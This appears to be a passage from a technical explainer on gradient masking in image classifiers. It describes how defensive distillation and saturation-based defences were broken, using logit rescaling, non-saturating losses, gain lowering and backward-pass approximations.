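The researchers wrote that even an attacker who knew about the distillation would have no clear way to exploit it. They did not test the defence against FGSM or the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues, and acknowledged that it might be vulnerable to them.

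### Why the logits grew

The argument about sensitivity assumed fixed logits, but training can change them. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained at temperature T can compensate for the division by T by making its logits about T times larger. The two effects cancel during training, so the network reaches the same low loss. When the defender sets T back to 1, the logits are still large but are no longer scaled down.

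Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by summing the absolute values of the logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large. They explained in a second paper that year that, at this scale, the probabilities of the wrong classes usually round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so does the gradient. For example, a gap of 1.1 between the top two logits would leave an ordinary network quite uncertain, but multiplying it by 100 gives a gap of 110, which is large enough to make the second class's probability round to zero.

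Szegedy and colleagues' attack also fails on such a network. Its targeted cross-entropy loss should have a nonzero gradient in exact arithmetic, so the attack probably fails because the software rounds the target class's probability to zero before taking the logarithm.

### Dividing the logits by the temperature

The repair follows directly from the diagnosis. In a copy of the network, the attacker replaces the output with

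F'(x) = softmax(z(x)/T)

and computes gradients through F'. The attacker could equally divide the weights and biases of the last layer by T, a rescaling of the readout layer that also works for saturated ReLU networks. Dividing by a positive constant preserves the order of the logits, so the copy and the deployed network assign the same label to every input. Any adversarial example for the copy is therefore one for the deployed network too, and the attacker does not have to hope that it transfers.

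In their first paper, Carlini and Wagner built this division into JSMA and made two other changes. They took the gradient of the probabilities instead of the logits, and they simplified the rule for choosing which pixel to alter. Their new rule picks the pixel with the largest value of

2·∂F'_t/∂x_p − Σⱼ ∂F'ⱼ/∂x_p

where t is the target class. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the sum on the right is zero, so the rule simply picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

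The modified attack made an MNIST network distilled at T = 100 assign the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on only 86% of images and needed to change 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner admitted that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the distilled network, because they had tuned the attack against it. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

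In the second paper, Carlini and Wagner noted that distillation still resisted FGSM after the attacker divided the logits by T. They took this result from a follow-up by Papernot and McDaniel and could not explain it. Restoring the gradient guarantees a usable direction at the original image, but one large step in that direction can still fail to produce an adversarial example, as it does in networks trained on FGSM examples. It is unclear whether that happened here.

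### A loss that does not saturate

The other repair leaves out the softmax altogether. For a target class t, Carlini and Wagner used the loss

f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t , −κ )

and minimised ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where c sets the relative importance of fooling the network and keeping the change small. The first argument of f is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. Its derivative is +1 with respect to that class's logit and −1 with respect to the target's, however large the lead is. The constant κ makes the search continue until the target leads by at least κ. With κ = 0, it stops as soon as the target catches up.

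A test on MNIST compared seven losses on ordinary networks with randomly chosen targets. The logit difference succeeded every time. With the same method of keeping pixels between 0 and 1, a loss that asks for the target's probability to exceed one half succeeded in only 55% of cases. It fails even without underflow, because the target's probability hardly responds to small changes near the original image. The loss's weight, c, must therefore be huge for the attack to make any progress, and it averaged about a million. As soon as the perturbation grows, the gradient rises exponentially, and with the same c the loss far outweighs the perturbation's size. Saturation can thus harm an attack that weighs the loss against distance long before it harms one that uses only the gradient's signs.

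Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference attacks succeeded on 100% of images against networks distilled at T = 100, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in all three norms they tested (L0, L2 and L∞). The table gives the average perturbation size for random targets.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
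| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where they also found no relation between the temperature and the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find (a correlation of −0.05). It understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the perturbations nearly doubled in size, although they remained very small.

They also broke the defence with a transfer attack from an ordinary MNIST network, using κ to make that network strongly confident in the wrong label. At κ = 40, nearly all the altered images fooled the distilled network. κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

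### Why the logit version of JSMA also failed

An attack that uses logits can still fail. The original version of JSMA used the derivatives of the logits, so the softmax could not have masked its gradient. Papernot and colleagues switched to the probabilities when they tested distillation, but Carlini and Wagner found that the logit version failed too, because of the way it selects pixels.

For each pair of pixels, JSMA computes α, the amount by which increasing both would raise the target's logit, and β, the combined change in all the other logits. It considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, and picks the one with the largest value of −αβ. This rule treats all the other classes equally, however unlikely they are. If a change raises the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, JSMA rejects it. But a class whose logit rises from −100 to −85 still has almost no probability,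 so the change would have helped the attacker. The softmax gives such a class almost no weight, which is why Carlini and Wagner's modified JSMA returned to using probabilities after dividing the logits by T.

Carlini and Wagner argued that distillation magnifies the problem by making the logits larger, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If distillation multiplied every logit by the same constant, α and β would grow in proportion and JSMA would choose the same pixels as before. Distillation must also have changed how the logits vary relative to one another, for example by making those of unlikely classes fluctuate more. Carlini and Wagner measured the average size of the logits, which does not show whether this change occurred.

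### Losses that set their own scale

Dividing by T requires the attacker to know T, or at least to guess a sensible value. Later losses work out the scale from the logits themselves. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, proposed the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here π1, π2 and π3 are the classes with the largest, second-largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong. DLR needs at least three classes.

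A loss from 2023 by Yu and Xu, called MIFPE for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", keeps the cross-entropy and rescales what goes into it:

L_MIFPE(z, y) = L(z/Δ, y), where Δ = z_π1 − z_π2

Every image then has a gap of exactly 1 between its top two logits. This is equivalent to dividing by a T that is recomputed for each image at every step of the attack. In the four-pixel example with a multiplier of 250, MIFPE divides the logits by 125, and the wrong class gets a probability of 0.27 instead of zero. Backpropagation must treat Δ as a constant. Otherwise, the rescaled gap would stay at 1 whatever the attacker did, and with two classes the gradient would be exactly zero.

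Yu and colleagues asked whether 1 is the best gap. Suppose the attacker multiplies the logits by c = t/Δ, which makes the gap t. While the label is still correct, the attack succeeds by closing this gap, and the part of the gradient that does so is

c(1 − p₁)∇(z_π2 − z_π1)

where p₁ is the leading class's probability after rescaling. If rounding can alter this term by at most a fixed amount e, the relative error is at most e divided by the size of the term. They set e to 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers. Rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic usually shrink along with the number, but a fixed e is a reasonable model of the subtraction 1 − p₁, where p₁ itself is close to 1.

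The bound on the error is therefore smallest when c(1 − p₁) is largest. Increasing t raises c but makes 1 − p₁ shrink exponentially, so the best value lies in between, at

t* = ΔB(B − 1) / (−S)

with B = Σⱼ exp(c(zⱼ − z_π1)) and S = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z_π1)·exp(c(zⱼ − z_π1)). Since B and S depend on t as well, this is an equation to solve. With two classes it simplifies to t* = 1 + exp(−t*), which gives about 1.28 whatever the original gap.

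Once the label is wrong, the relevant factor is c·p₁, which keeps growing with t. The limit is now underflow in the correct class's probability, so Yu and colleagues set

t* = max{ 1, λΔ / (z_π1 − z_y) }

where λ is the underflow limit of the number format, such as 103.2789 for 32-bit numbers. Their loss, T-MIFPE, is the cross-entropy of t*·z/Δ, with t* recomputed at each step.

### How much the newer losses gain

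With two classes, T-MIFPE can probably improve only slightly on MIFPE, because raising the gap from 1 to 1.28 increases c(1 − p₁) by less than 4%. The improvement is larger when many wrong classes have nearly equal logits. With nine wrong classes exactly tied, t* is about 2.1 and c(1 − p₁) rises by 43%.

Yu and colleagues compared the losses in 30 tests on published networks, using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a fixed random seed. The table gives robust accuracy in five of the tests, with L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column gives the robust accuracy listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for a set of attacks that takes at least 4,900 steps in total.

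| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large adversarially trained network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
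| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

Cross-entropy is most clearly misleading on the network trained with neural level sets, a method that controls the position of the decision boundary. Attacks with cross-entropy give a robust accuracy of 79%, about twice the true upper bound, while every loss that removes the scale of the logits or ignores the softmax reveals the overestimate. On most of the other CIFAR-10 networks, T-MIFPE gives a robust accuracy two or three percentage points lower than cross-entropy does.

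T-MIFPE improves on MIFPE by only about 0.03 percentage points on average, or three images in a test set of 10,000. It matched MIFPE or beat it by at most 0.19 points in 28 of the 30 tests, and was slightly worse in the two ImageNet tests. With only one random seed, an average gain that small could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues call the gains modest but significant given how little room for improvement remains. The theory does give a reason for choosing a gap near 1, which Yu and Xu had picked by experiment.

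Removing saturation also does not guarantee a strong attack. Plain cross-entropy beat the logit difference in 12 of the 30 tests, and DLR was weaker than the logit difference in all 30. Yu and colleagues suggest that the logit difference and DLR are weakened by discarding some of the logits. On the network trained with MMA, which tries to move the decision boundary away from the training images, even T-MIFPE leaves robust accuracy more than seven points above the RobustBench figure.

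It is also uncertain how much of MIFPE's success comes from smaller rounding errors, because rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives each wrong class. Yu and colleagues illustrate their theory with a ten-class example in which the top two logits are 3.8 and 3.6. Plain cross-entropy gives the runner-up 62% of the total weight on wrong classes. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 5, which raises the runner-up's share to 99.6%. The network in this example is far from saturated, and MIFPE makes it more confident, so a better gradient direction may explain the gain. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects, because it would reduce rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million without changing the class weights.

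### Models without a single set of logits

All of these methods assume that the network computes one list of logits and predicts the class with the largest. Some models instead average the outputs of several networks. A Bayesian neural network, for example, has a probability distribution over its weights. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, describe how such a model draws several sets of weights and averages the resulting predictions. If these predictions are probabilities, the model's output is

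p̄ = (1/S) Σₛ softmax(zₛ)

where zₛ is the list of logits from the s-th draw. There are now S lists of logits and none that belongs to the model as a whole.

Dividing each draw's logits by T before averaging the probabilities can change the predicted label. Suppose that, in three draws, the first of two classes leads the second by 20, −2 and −2. The first class's average probability is 0.41, so the model predicts the second class. At T = 10, the leads become 2, −0.2 and −0.2, the average rises to 0.59, and the prediction switches to the first class. A perturbation that fools the rescaled copy may therefore fail on the real model, so the attacker has to check each perturbation on the real model. Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities has the same drawback, because a single very confident draw can outweigh the others.

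Bayesian networks can also saturate in practice. Däubener and Fischer observed highly confident softmax predictions in a Bayesian network trained on pictures of clothing, and ran additional attacks on it using logits. They note that with cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction differs from the average of the gradients for the individual draws. An attacker who averages the individual gradients therefore attacks a slightly different loss.

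The attacker can replace the missing logits zᵢ with log p̄ᵢ in the logit-difference loss, since log p̄ᵢ ranks the classes exactly as the model does. The program must compute these logarithms directly from the logits of each draw, because a probability that has rounded to zero has no gradient.

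## Saturated hidden units and the lowering of their gain

Dividing the logits by a constant repairs the softmax, but it cannot bring back a gradient that has vanished in a hidden layer. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, write the input gradient as a product of two parts:

∇L = ψJ

Here ψ is the error signal, the probabilities minus the one-hot label, and J is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel. Rescaling the logits repairs only ψ. If J is zero because the hidden units are saturated, the product of J and ψ stays zero whatever ψ is, and the attacker has to change something inside the network.

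### Training for saturation

A defence from 2017 produced saturated hidden units on purpose. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took the idea from dendrites, the branches through which a biological neuron receives its input and which respond to it in a strongly nonlinear way. They added a term to the training loss that penalises hidden units for operating outside the flat parts of their activation function:

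total loss = L(x, y) + λ·Σ d(z), with the sum over all hidden units

Here z is the input to a unit's activation function, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and d(z) is the distance from z to the nearest value where that function has zero slope. The form comes from earlier work by Goroshin and LeCun on auto-encoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input.

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), which is flat for every negative z. Its distance from the flat region equals its output, and the penalty pushes that output towards zero. A sigmoid's slope approaches zero at both ends without ever reaching it, so the penalty uses the slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), instead of the distance. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 but 0.0066 at z = 5. Penalizing it therefore pushes sigmoid outputs towards 0 or 1.

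Nayebi and Ganguli tested the idea on MNIST with a fully connected sigmoid network, a fully connected ReLU network, and a convolutional network. They reported that saturated networks were more accurate under FGSM with ε = 0.25 than adversarially trained ones, even though the saturated networks were trained without adversarial examples. This would have been a considerable advance, because adversarial training has to compute new perturbations throughout training and the penalty does not.

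### Why the defence looked robust

FGSM takes only one step, so Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks. They chose a source image and a wrong target class, then used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to recent gradients, to lower the cross-entropy loss for the target. An ordinary network usually gave the wrong label in fewer than ten steps. On the saturated network, the attack failed for several pairs of source and target classes, such as 3 and 7, even after 30 million steps.

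The next attack used L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. It always fooled the ordinary network, usually within one or two iterations. Against the saturated sigmoid network, it failed for most pairs of classes after 1,000 iterations, even when it started from the images the network was least confident about. When it started from the images the network was most confident about, it succeeded in only five cases.

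These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the update rule placed no limit on the total change to the image. The attack could have turned the 3 into an ordinary 7, which the network would almost certainly have labelled "7", so the failed searches missed solutions that existed.

Nayebi and Ganguli observed that the image kept changing during the Adam run and that its distance from the original grew before levelling off, so the gradient cannot have been exactly zero throughout. But the steps may have followed rounding errors or been too small to matter. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. With a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁶ and the common learning rate of 0.001, 30 million steps would move a pixel by about 0.0003.

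Nayebi and Ganguli also offered two explanations of why saturation should give real robustness. One is geometric. They measured how far the network's output probabilities move when the input moves a little, using the Fisher information, a standard way to measure distances between probability distributions. For a small change dx in the input, the squared distance in the output is

dl² = dxᵀ Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J dx

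where p is the vector of class probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. They then moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another. In the ordinary network dl varied smoothly along the path. In the saturated one it was almost zero nearly everywhere, with a sharp peak where the predicted class changed.

They also examined the singular values of J, which measure how strongly the logits respond to changes in particular directions. Several rose at such a transition in the ordinary network, but only one did in the saturated network. Nayebi and Ganguli concluded that an attacker would have trouble crossing the flat regions and would have few sensitive directions to exploit.

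The flatness is hardly independent evidence, though, because dl is small for the same reasons that the gradient is. The matrix in the middle of the formula vanishes when the softmax saturates, and J vanishes when the hidden units saturate. A path between two whole digits also gives little information about the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Having only one sensitive direction does not protect a network if a small step in that direction changes the label.

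Their other explanation concerns the weights. Saturated networks had weight distributions with high kurtosis, meaning that most weights were close to zero and a few were very large. To show why this might help, Nayebi and Ganguli analysed a linear classifier with two prototypes, w₁ and w₂, at right angles to each other. An input belongs to the class whose prototype has the larger dot product with it. If the input is w₁ itself, the strongest perturbation in the maximum norm is ε·sign(w₂ − w₁), and it changes the label when

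ε > ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

The L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values. For a vector with n entries and an L2 norm of 1, it ranges from 1, when a single entry is nonzero, to √n, when all entries have the same size. Concentrating the weights in a few entries lowers the norm, so the attacker needs a larger ε.

Nayebi and Ganguli drew random vectors with 20,000 entries and divided the required ε by the average size of an entry of w₁. Raising the kurtosis increased this ratio by almost 40% over Gaussian weights. When they drew the entries from the weights of trained networks, the ratio was up to 300% higher for the saturated network than for the ordinary one.

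The mechanism is real for linear classifiers, but the toy model is a poor match for the problem it is meant to explain. For Gaussian weights the ratio is about 1.11, so even without high kurtosis the attacker has to change every entry by more than its typical size, while real networks fail under much smaller changes.

### Lowering the gain in a copy

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own saturated networks following the published description and examined the input gradients that FGSM used.

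In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98.2% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The remaining entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's, which made them vulnerable to rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged, and the network's accuracy under attack was in effect its accuracy on clean images.

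Those two percentages also imply that the gradient tended to vanish for a whole image at once. The 97.9% of images with all-zero gradients account for nearly all of the zero entries, and most entries in the other images were nonzero, as one would expect if the zeros arise in layers that every path from the pixels to the loss has to cross.

Brendel and Bethge's repair uses the gain, the factor that multiplies a sigmoid's input. It has four steps:

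1. Make a copy of the network and replace every σ(z) in the copy with σ(gz), where g is less than 1.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss in this copy.
3. Use its signs to make the FGSM perturbation in the usual way.
4. Add the perturbation to the image and give the result to the original network, whose gain is still 1.

A lower gain makes each sigmoid less steep at its centre but much steeper in the regions where the units had been saturated. A unit's output is still above one half when its input is positive and below one half when its input is negative. The attacker uses the altered network only to compute a direction and counts a success only if the original network makes a mistake, so errors in the copy cannot produce a false success.

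For the saturated ReLU network, Brendel and Bethge found that the softmax had saturated, and they scaled down the readout layer, which computes the logits. They report each network's accuracy on clean images, under ordinary FGSM, and under FGSM with the repaired gradient.

| Network | Clean images | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
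| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

When FGSM used the repaired gradient, the saturated sigmoid network did slightly worse than the ordinary network did under ordinary FGSM. The saturated ReLU network kept a small advantage under this one-step attack, with 8.4% accuracy against 0.2% for the ordinary ReLU network.

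The reproduced networks also had the high-kurtosis weights that Nayebi and Ganguli described. Any protection this gave was not enough to stop a single-step gradient attack.

### A two-input example

Take a single sigmoid unit with two inputs:

z = 400(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the network predicts class A when σ(z) > 1/2, which happens whenever x₁ > x₂, and class B otherwise. The input x = (0.6, 0.5) has correct class A and gives z = 40.

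To make the network predict B, the attacker needs to lower σ(z). By the chain rule, the derivative of σ(z) with respect to x₁ is 400σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the derivative with respect to x₂ is the same with a minus sign. In exact arithmetic, σ(40) is about 1 − 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. A computer rounds this to 1 in both the 32-bit and the 64-bit format, so 1 − σ(z) and both derivatives become 0, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

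With the gain lowered to 0.05, the copy computes σ(0.05 × 40) = σ(2), or about 0.88. The derivative of σ(gz) with respect to z is gσ(gz)(1 − σ(gz)), which is 0.05 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.005. Multiplying by the weights gives an input gradient of about (2.1, −2.1), so the attacker should lower x₁ and raise x₂. A step of 0.06 leads to x' = (0.54, 0.56). In the original network, z is then 400 × (−0.02) = −8, the output is 0.0003, and the label changes to B.

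Another repair leaves the gain alone and computes the same derivative without subtracting from 1, the step that lost the information. Since 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z), the slope of the sigmoid can be written as σ(z)σ(−z). The program can compute σ(−40) directly as 1/(1 + exp(40)), about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, which both formats can represent.

| Computation of the slope | Input gradient | Result of a step of 0.06 |
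|---|---|---|
| σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) at gain 1 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.5), still class A |
| The same formula at gain 0.05 | (2.1, −2.1) | (0.54, 0.56), class B |
| σ(z)σ(−z) at gain 1 | (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵) | (0.54, 0.56), class B |

A sigmoid unit has the same rounding limits as a two-class softmax. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual formula for its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), gives zero once z exceeds about 17, but stays nonzero for negative z down to about −103. Computing the slope as σ(z)σ(−z) extends the positive limit to about 103 as well.

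It is still not a complete substitute for lowering the gain. A path through three hidden layers with inputs of 40 multiplies three slopes of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, giving about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number but not for a 64-bit one. If the inputs are in the thousands, σ(−z) rounds to zero in either format.

The example also has the geometry that Nayebi and Ganguli associated with robustness. Its output falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as x₁ − x₂ goes from about 0.0115 to −0.0115, and is nearly constant elsewhere. Only one input direction matters at the transition. Yet any perturbation budget above 0.05 is enough to change the label.

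### Numerical zeros and true zeros

The sigmoid's derivative in this example is a numerical zero. The exact value is positive, and the computer loses it by rounding. An inactive ReLU has a true zero. To see the difference, replace the sigmoid with

h = max(0, 400(x₂ − x₁))

and let the network predict B when h is above 4. At x = (0.6, 0.5) the unit's input is −40 and its output is 0. The same step of 0.06 as before would raise the unit's input to 8 and change the label to B. But the slope at −40 is zero in exact arithmetic, so neither more precise numbers nor a rearranged formula can recover a direction.

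Changing the gain cannot help either. For any positive g,

max(0, gz) = g·max(0, z)

so a unit with a negative input stays inactive and its slope stays zero. An attacker has to get past such a unit in another way, for example by pretending during backpropagation that its slope is not zero.

The attack on the saturated ReLU network could still work because some ReLU units must respond to the image for the network to classify it, and the gradient can pass through these units. If all of them were inactive, every image would produce the same logits. The remaining obstacle in Brendel and Bethge's network was that ψ, the softmax part of the gradient, had been lost, and scaling down the readout layer restored it. The inactive units might explain why 8.4% of images survived the attack, since the gradient contains no information about units that would switch on only after a larger change to the image.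 Brendel and Bethge did not investigate this.

The equation above also implies that lowering the gain of a whole ReLU layer multiplies its output by a constant. That constant passes through the later layers, so apart from the effect of the biases, lowering the gain only rescales the logits. Gupta and Ajanthan use this to argue that one scale factor for the whole network is enough. They acknowledge that scaling has a limit, since multiplying J by a constant leaves any zero singular value at zero.

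They studied binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or 1, a restriction meant to save memory and computation, not to defend against attacks. On CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD with 20 restarts and a budget of 8 brightness levels reduced the accuracy of an ordinary VGG-16 image classifier to 0%, but a version with binary weights kept 38.5%. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network fooled the binary networks more often than perturbations computed from the binary networks' own gradients, which is a sign of masking.

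Gupta and Ajanthan first set the scale factor β to the inverse of the average singular value of J, so that changes in the input stay about the same size on average when they reach the logits. They then adjust β if necessary to keep the correct class's probability a fixed distance below 1. With this rescaling, PGD succeeded on nearly every image. Saturation can therefore make an undefended network look robust, and the attack needed no change to the hidden layers in these networks.

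They decided against a separate scale for each layer because it can move the decision boundary. Brendel and Bethge accept that risk in their sigmoid attack. Suppose a network predicts A when σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) is above 1.5, and z₁ and z₂ are both 40. At gain 1 the sum is almost exactly 2. In a copy of the network with the gain lowered to 0.05, the sum is 1.76 and the label is still A. At gain 0.01 the sum is 1.20, and the copy predicts B. The copy's gradient may still point in a useful direction, but its labels do not reliably match the original's.

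### How far to lower the gain

According to Brendel and Bethge, their attack works because a modest reduction in gain makes the gradient much more stable while barely changing the activations, which stay close to 0 and 1. Their measurements suggest that a high success rate requires a much larger reduction. They varied the gain of the copy, attacked the original network each time, and found FGSM highly successful for gains below 10⁻³. At larger gains, zeros appeared in the gradient, and the success rate fell as the zeros became more common.

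Dividing by a thousand is a large change for a unit like the one in the example. With z = 40 and a gain of 0.001, the output is σ(0.04), or 0.51, which is far from saturated. The explanation and the measurements can both be right only if the sigmoid inputs were in the thousands. For example, an input of 5,000 becomes 5 at that gain, and the output is still 0.993.

Such inputs are possible. If zero gradients begin to appear at a gain just above 0.001 because individual sigmoids round to 1, the inputs to those sigmoids must be at least about 17,000 before the gain is applied. The inputs could be smaller if the zeros come instead from the softmax or from multiplying small slopes across layers. Brendel and Bethge don't give a typical value for the inputs.

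If the inputs were in fact moderate, the successful copies were operating near the centre of their sigmoids, where

σ(gz) ≈ 1/2 + gz/4

A network of such units is nearly linear. Its gradient depends mostly on the weights and hardly at all on which units the image switches on or off. That gradient could still guide an attack well enough on MNIST, which even linear classifiers handle fairly well, but it is less certain to work on harder images.

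For a single unit with a given input z, the copy's slope with respect to z, gσ(gz)σ(−gz), is steepest when the gain g makes gz about 1.54, so a unit with an input of 40 needs a gain of about 0.04. But a network has many units with different inputs, and no single gain suits them all.

Units in a spiking network send a pulse when an internal potential crosses a threshold. The step at the threshold has no useful derivative, so attackers substitute a smooth one during backpropagation. The attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) makes the substitute flatter when the potentials are more spread out, so that it covers more of the units. This attack changes only the backward pass, but by the same reasoning, an attacker might choose a sigmoid's gain for each layer from the spread of its inputs.

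Lowering the gain, like rescaling the logits, changes the direction of the gradient. Consider two hidden units with inputs of 40 and 60. At gain 1, the exact slope of the first is about 500 million times that of the second. At gain 0.05, their inputs become 2 and 3, and the ratio falls to 2.3. When the two units' contributions to a pixel's gradient have opposite signs, the first unit almost always determines the sign of the exact gradient. Following that gradient can be a mistake if the second unit has larger weights and is the only one the attacker could flip within budget.

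The attack may therefore succeed partly because its direction is better, even though Brendel and Bethge describe the problem as numerical. They found that ordinary FGSM succeeded 62% of the time on the 2.1% of images where the gradient was not entirely zero. Using the lower-gain copy, the attack succeeded on about 98% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Either explanation could account for the difference, because the nonzero gradients were so small that rounding may have corrupted them. Attacking with the original network's gradient, computed in very high precision, would distinguish between the two explanations.

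### How much of the defence is left

Brendel and Bethge's reply is convincing for the networks they trained, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7% without any change to the networks. It is a less complete test of the 2017 defence. They worked without the original source code and acknowledged that their implementation might differ from Nayebi and Ganguli's in ways that matter. They did not attack a convolutional network or repeat the targeted Adam and L-BFGS attacks with a repaired gradient. They also did not state their ε, so it is unclear whether they used the original 0.25.

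These gaps leave little support for the defence. Brendel and Bethge claimed only that nobody had yet shown its robustness to be more than a numerical effect, and the burden of proof lay with the defenders. Nayebi and Ganguli appear never to have published a direct response. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, an essay on combining physics, neuroscience and AI, Ganguli (2026) still lists robustness among the advantages of brains over machines and describes adversarial examples as an unsolved problem, but does not mention the saturation defence.

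There is also a simple reason to doubt that saturation protects a network. A unit with weights w and input z = w·x + b crosses from one side of its sigmoid to the other when the attacker can shift z by more than |z|. Under a maximum-norm budget the largest possible shift is ε‖w‖₁, so the attacker needs

ε > |z| / ‖w‖₁

In the two-input example, the required ε is 40/800 = 0.05. Multiplying both weights by ten raises z to 400 and ‖w‖₁ to 8,000, so the unit is far more saturated but the required ε is still 0.05.

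Training can lower the penalty d(z) for a sigmoid unit by moving the unit's threshold away from the data, which would make the unit harder to flip, or by scaling up the weights and bias, which would only hide the gradient. Because the penalty depends only on z, it does not distinguish between these two changes.

Fontana (2021), in *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons*, considers the saturation defence broken and gives a similar diagnosis. If a unit's positive weights have a large sum, a perturbation equal to 30% of that sum can move the unit from one saturated region to the other. He therefore tried saturation again with normalised weights. At the start of each training batch, he rescaled each unit's positive weights to sum to 1 and limited the total size of its negative weights to 1, so the network could no longer saturate its units just by increasing their weights.

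On MNIST with ε = 0.25, his four-layer network classified 76.9% of images correctly under FGSM and 66.1% under PGD, while an ordinary network scored 0.2% under FGSM. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.4% to 96.4%. At ε = 0.3, his network's accuracy under PGD was 56.9%, well below the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network achieved at the same ε under a long PGD run.

Saturation's share of this effect is hard to isolate because Fontana combined it with the weight normalisation, an extra filter on each unit's inputs and a further training term that rewards units whose inputs tend to be active together. The hidden layers are unlikely to make the gradient exactly zero. His activation function is σ(8x) with x between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid's input stays between −8 and 8 and its slope never falls below about 0.0003. Four such slopes multiply to about 10⁻¹⁴, which a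 32-bit floating-point number can represent. The gradient could still point in a poor direction, and attacking the network through a copy with a lower gain would test this with little computation.

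## Replacing the derivative on the backward pass only

Lowering the gain changes a network's outputs as well as its derivatives. An attacker can instead change only the derivatives and leave every output unchanged. This works even for a rounding step or an inactive ReLU, where the slope is exactly zero and changing the gain doesn't help. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

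### The rule and its simplest case

Suppose a network computes u = h(x) in its early layers, then v = s(u) in a layer without a useful derivative, and finally the loss ℓ(v). By the chain rule,

∇L = J_h(x)ᵀ · J_s(u)ᵀ · ∇ℓ(v)

where J_h and J_s contain the derivatives of h and s. If J_s is zero, the whole product is zero. The attacker therefore picks a smooth function g that resembles s and computes

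∇L ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ · J_g(u)ᵀ · ∇ℓ(v), still with v = s(u)

Only the middle factor changes. The forward pass still runs through s, so the later layers receive the same values as in the deployed network, and their derivatives at those values are exact. The derivative of g is called a surrogate derivative. In code, the attacker can write the layer as g(u) + stop(s(u) − g(u)), where backpropagation treats the output of stop() as a constant. The two copies of g(u) cancel on the forward pass, and only the derivative of g remains on the backward pass.

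If s barely changes its input, the attacker can use g(u) = u. The middle factor is then the identity matrix and drops out. This special case is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2013 as a way to train networks with discrete units. It is easy to apply to a defence that processes an image before classifying it. The attacker processes the image, computes the classifier's input gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to change the original.

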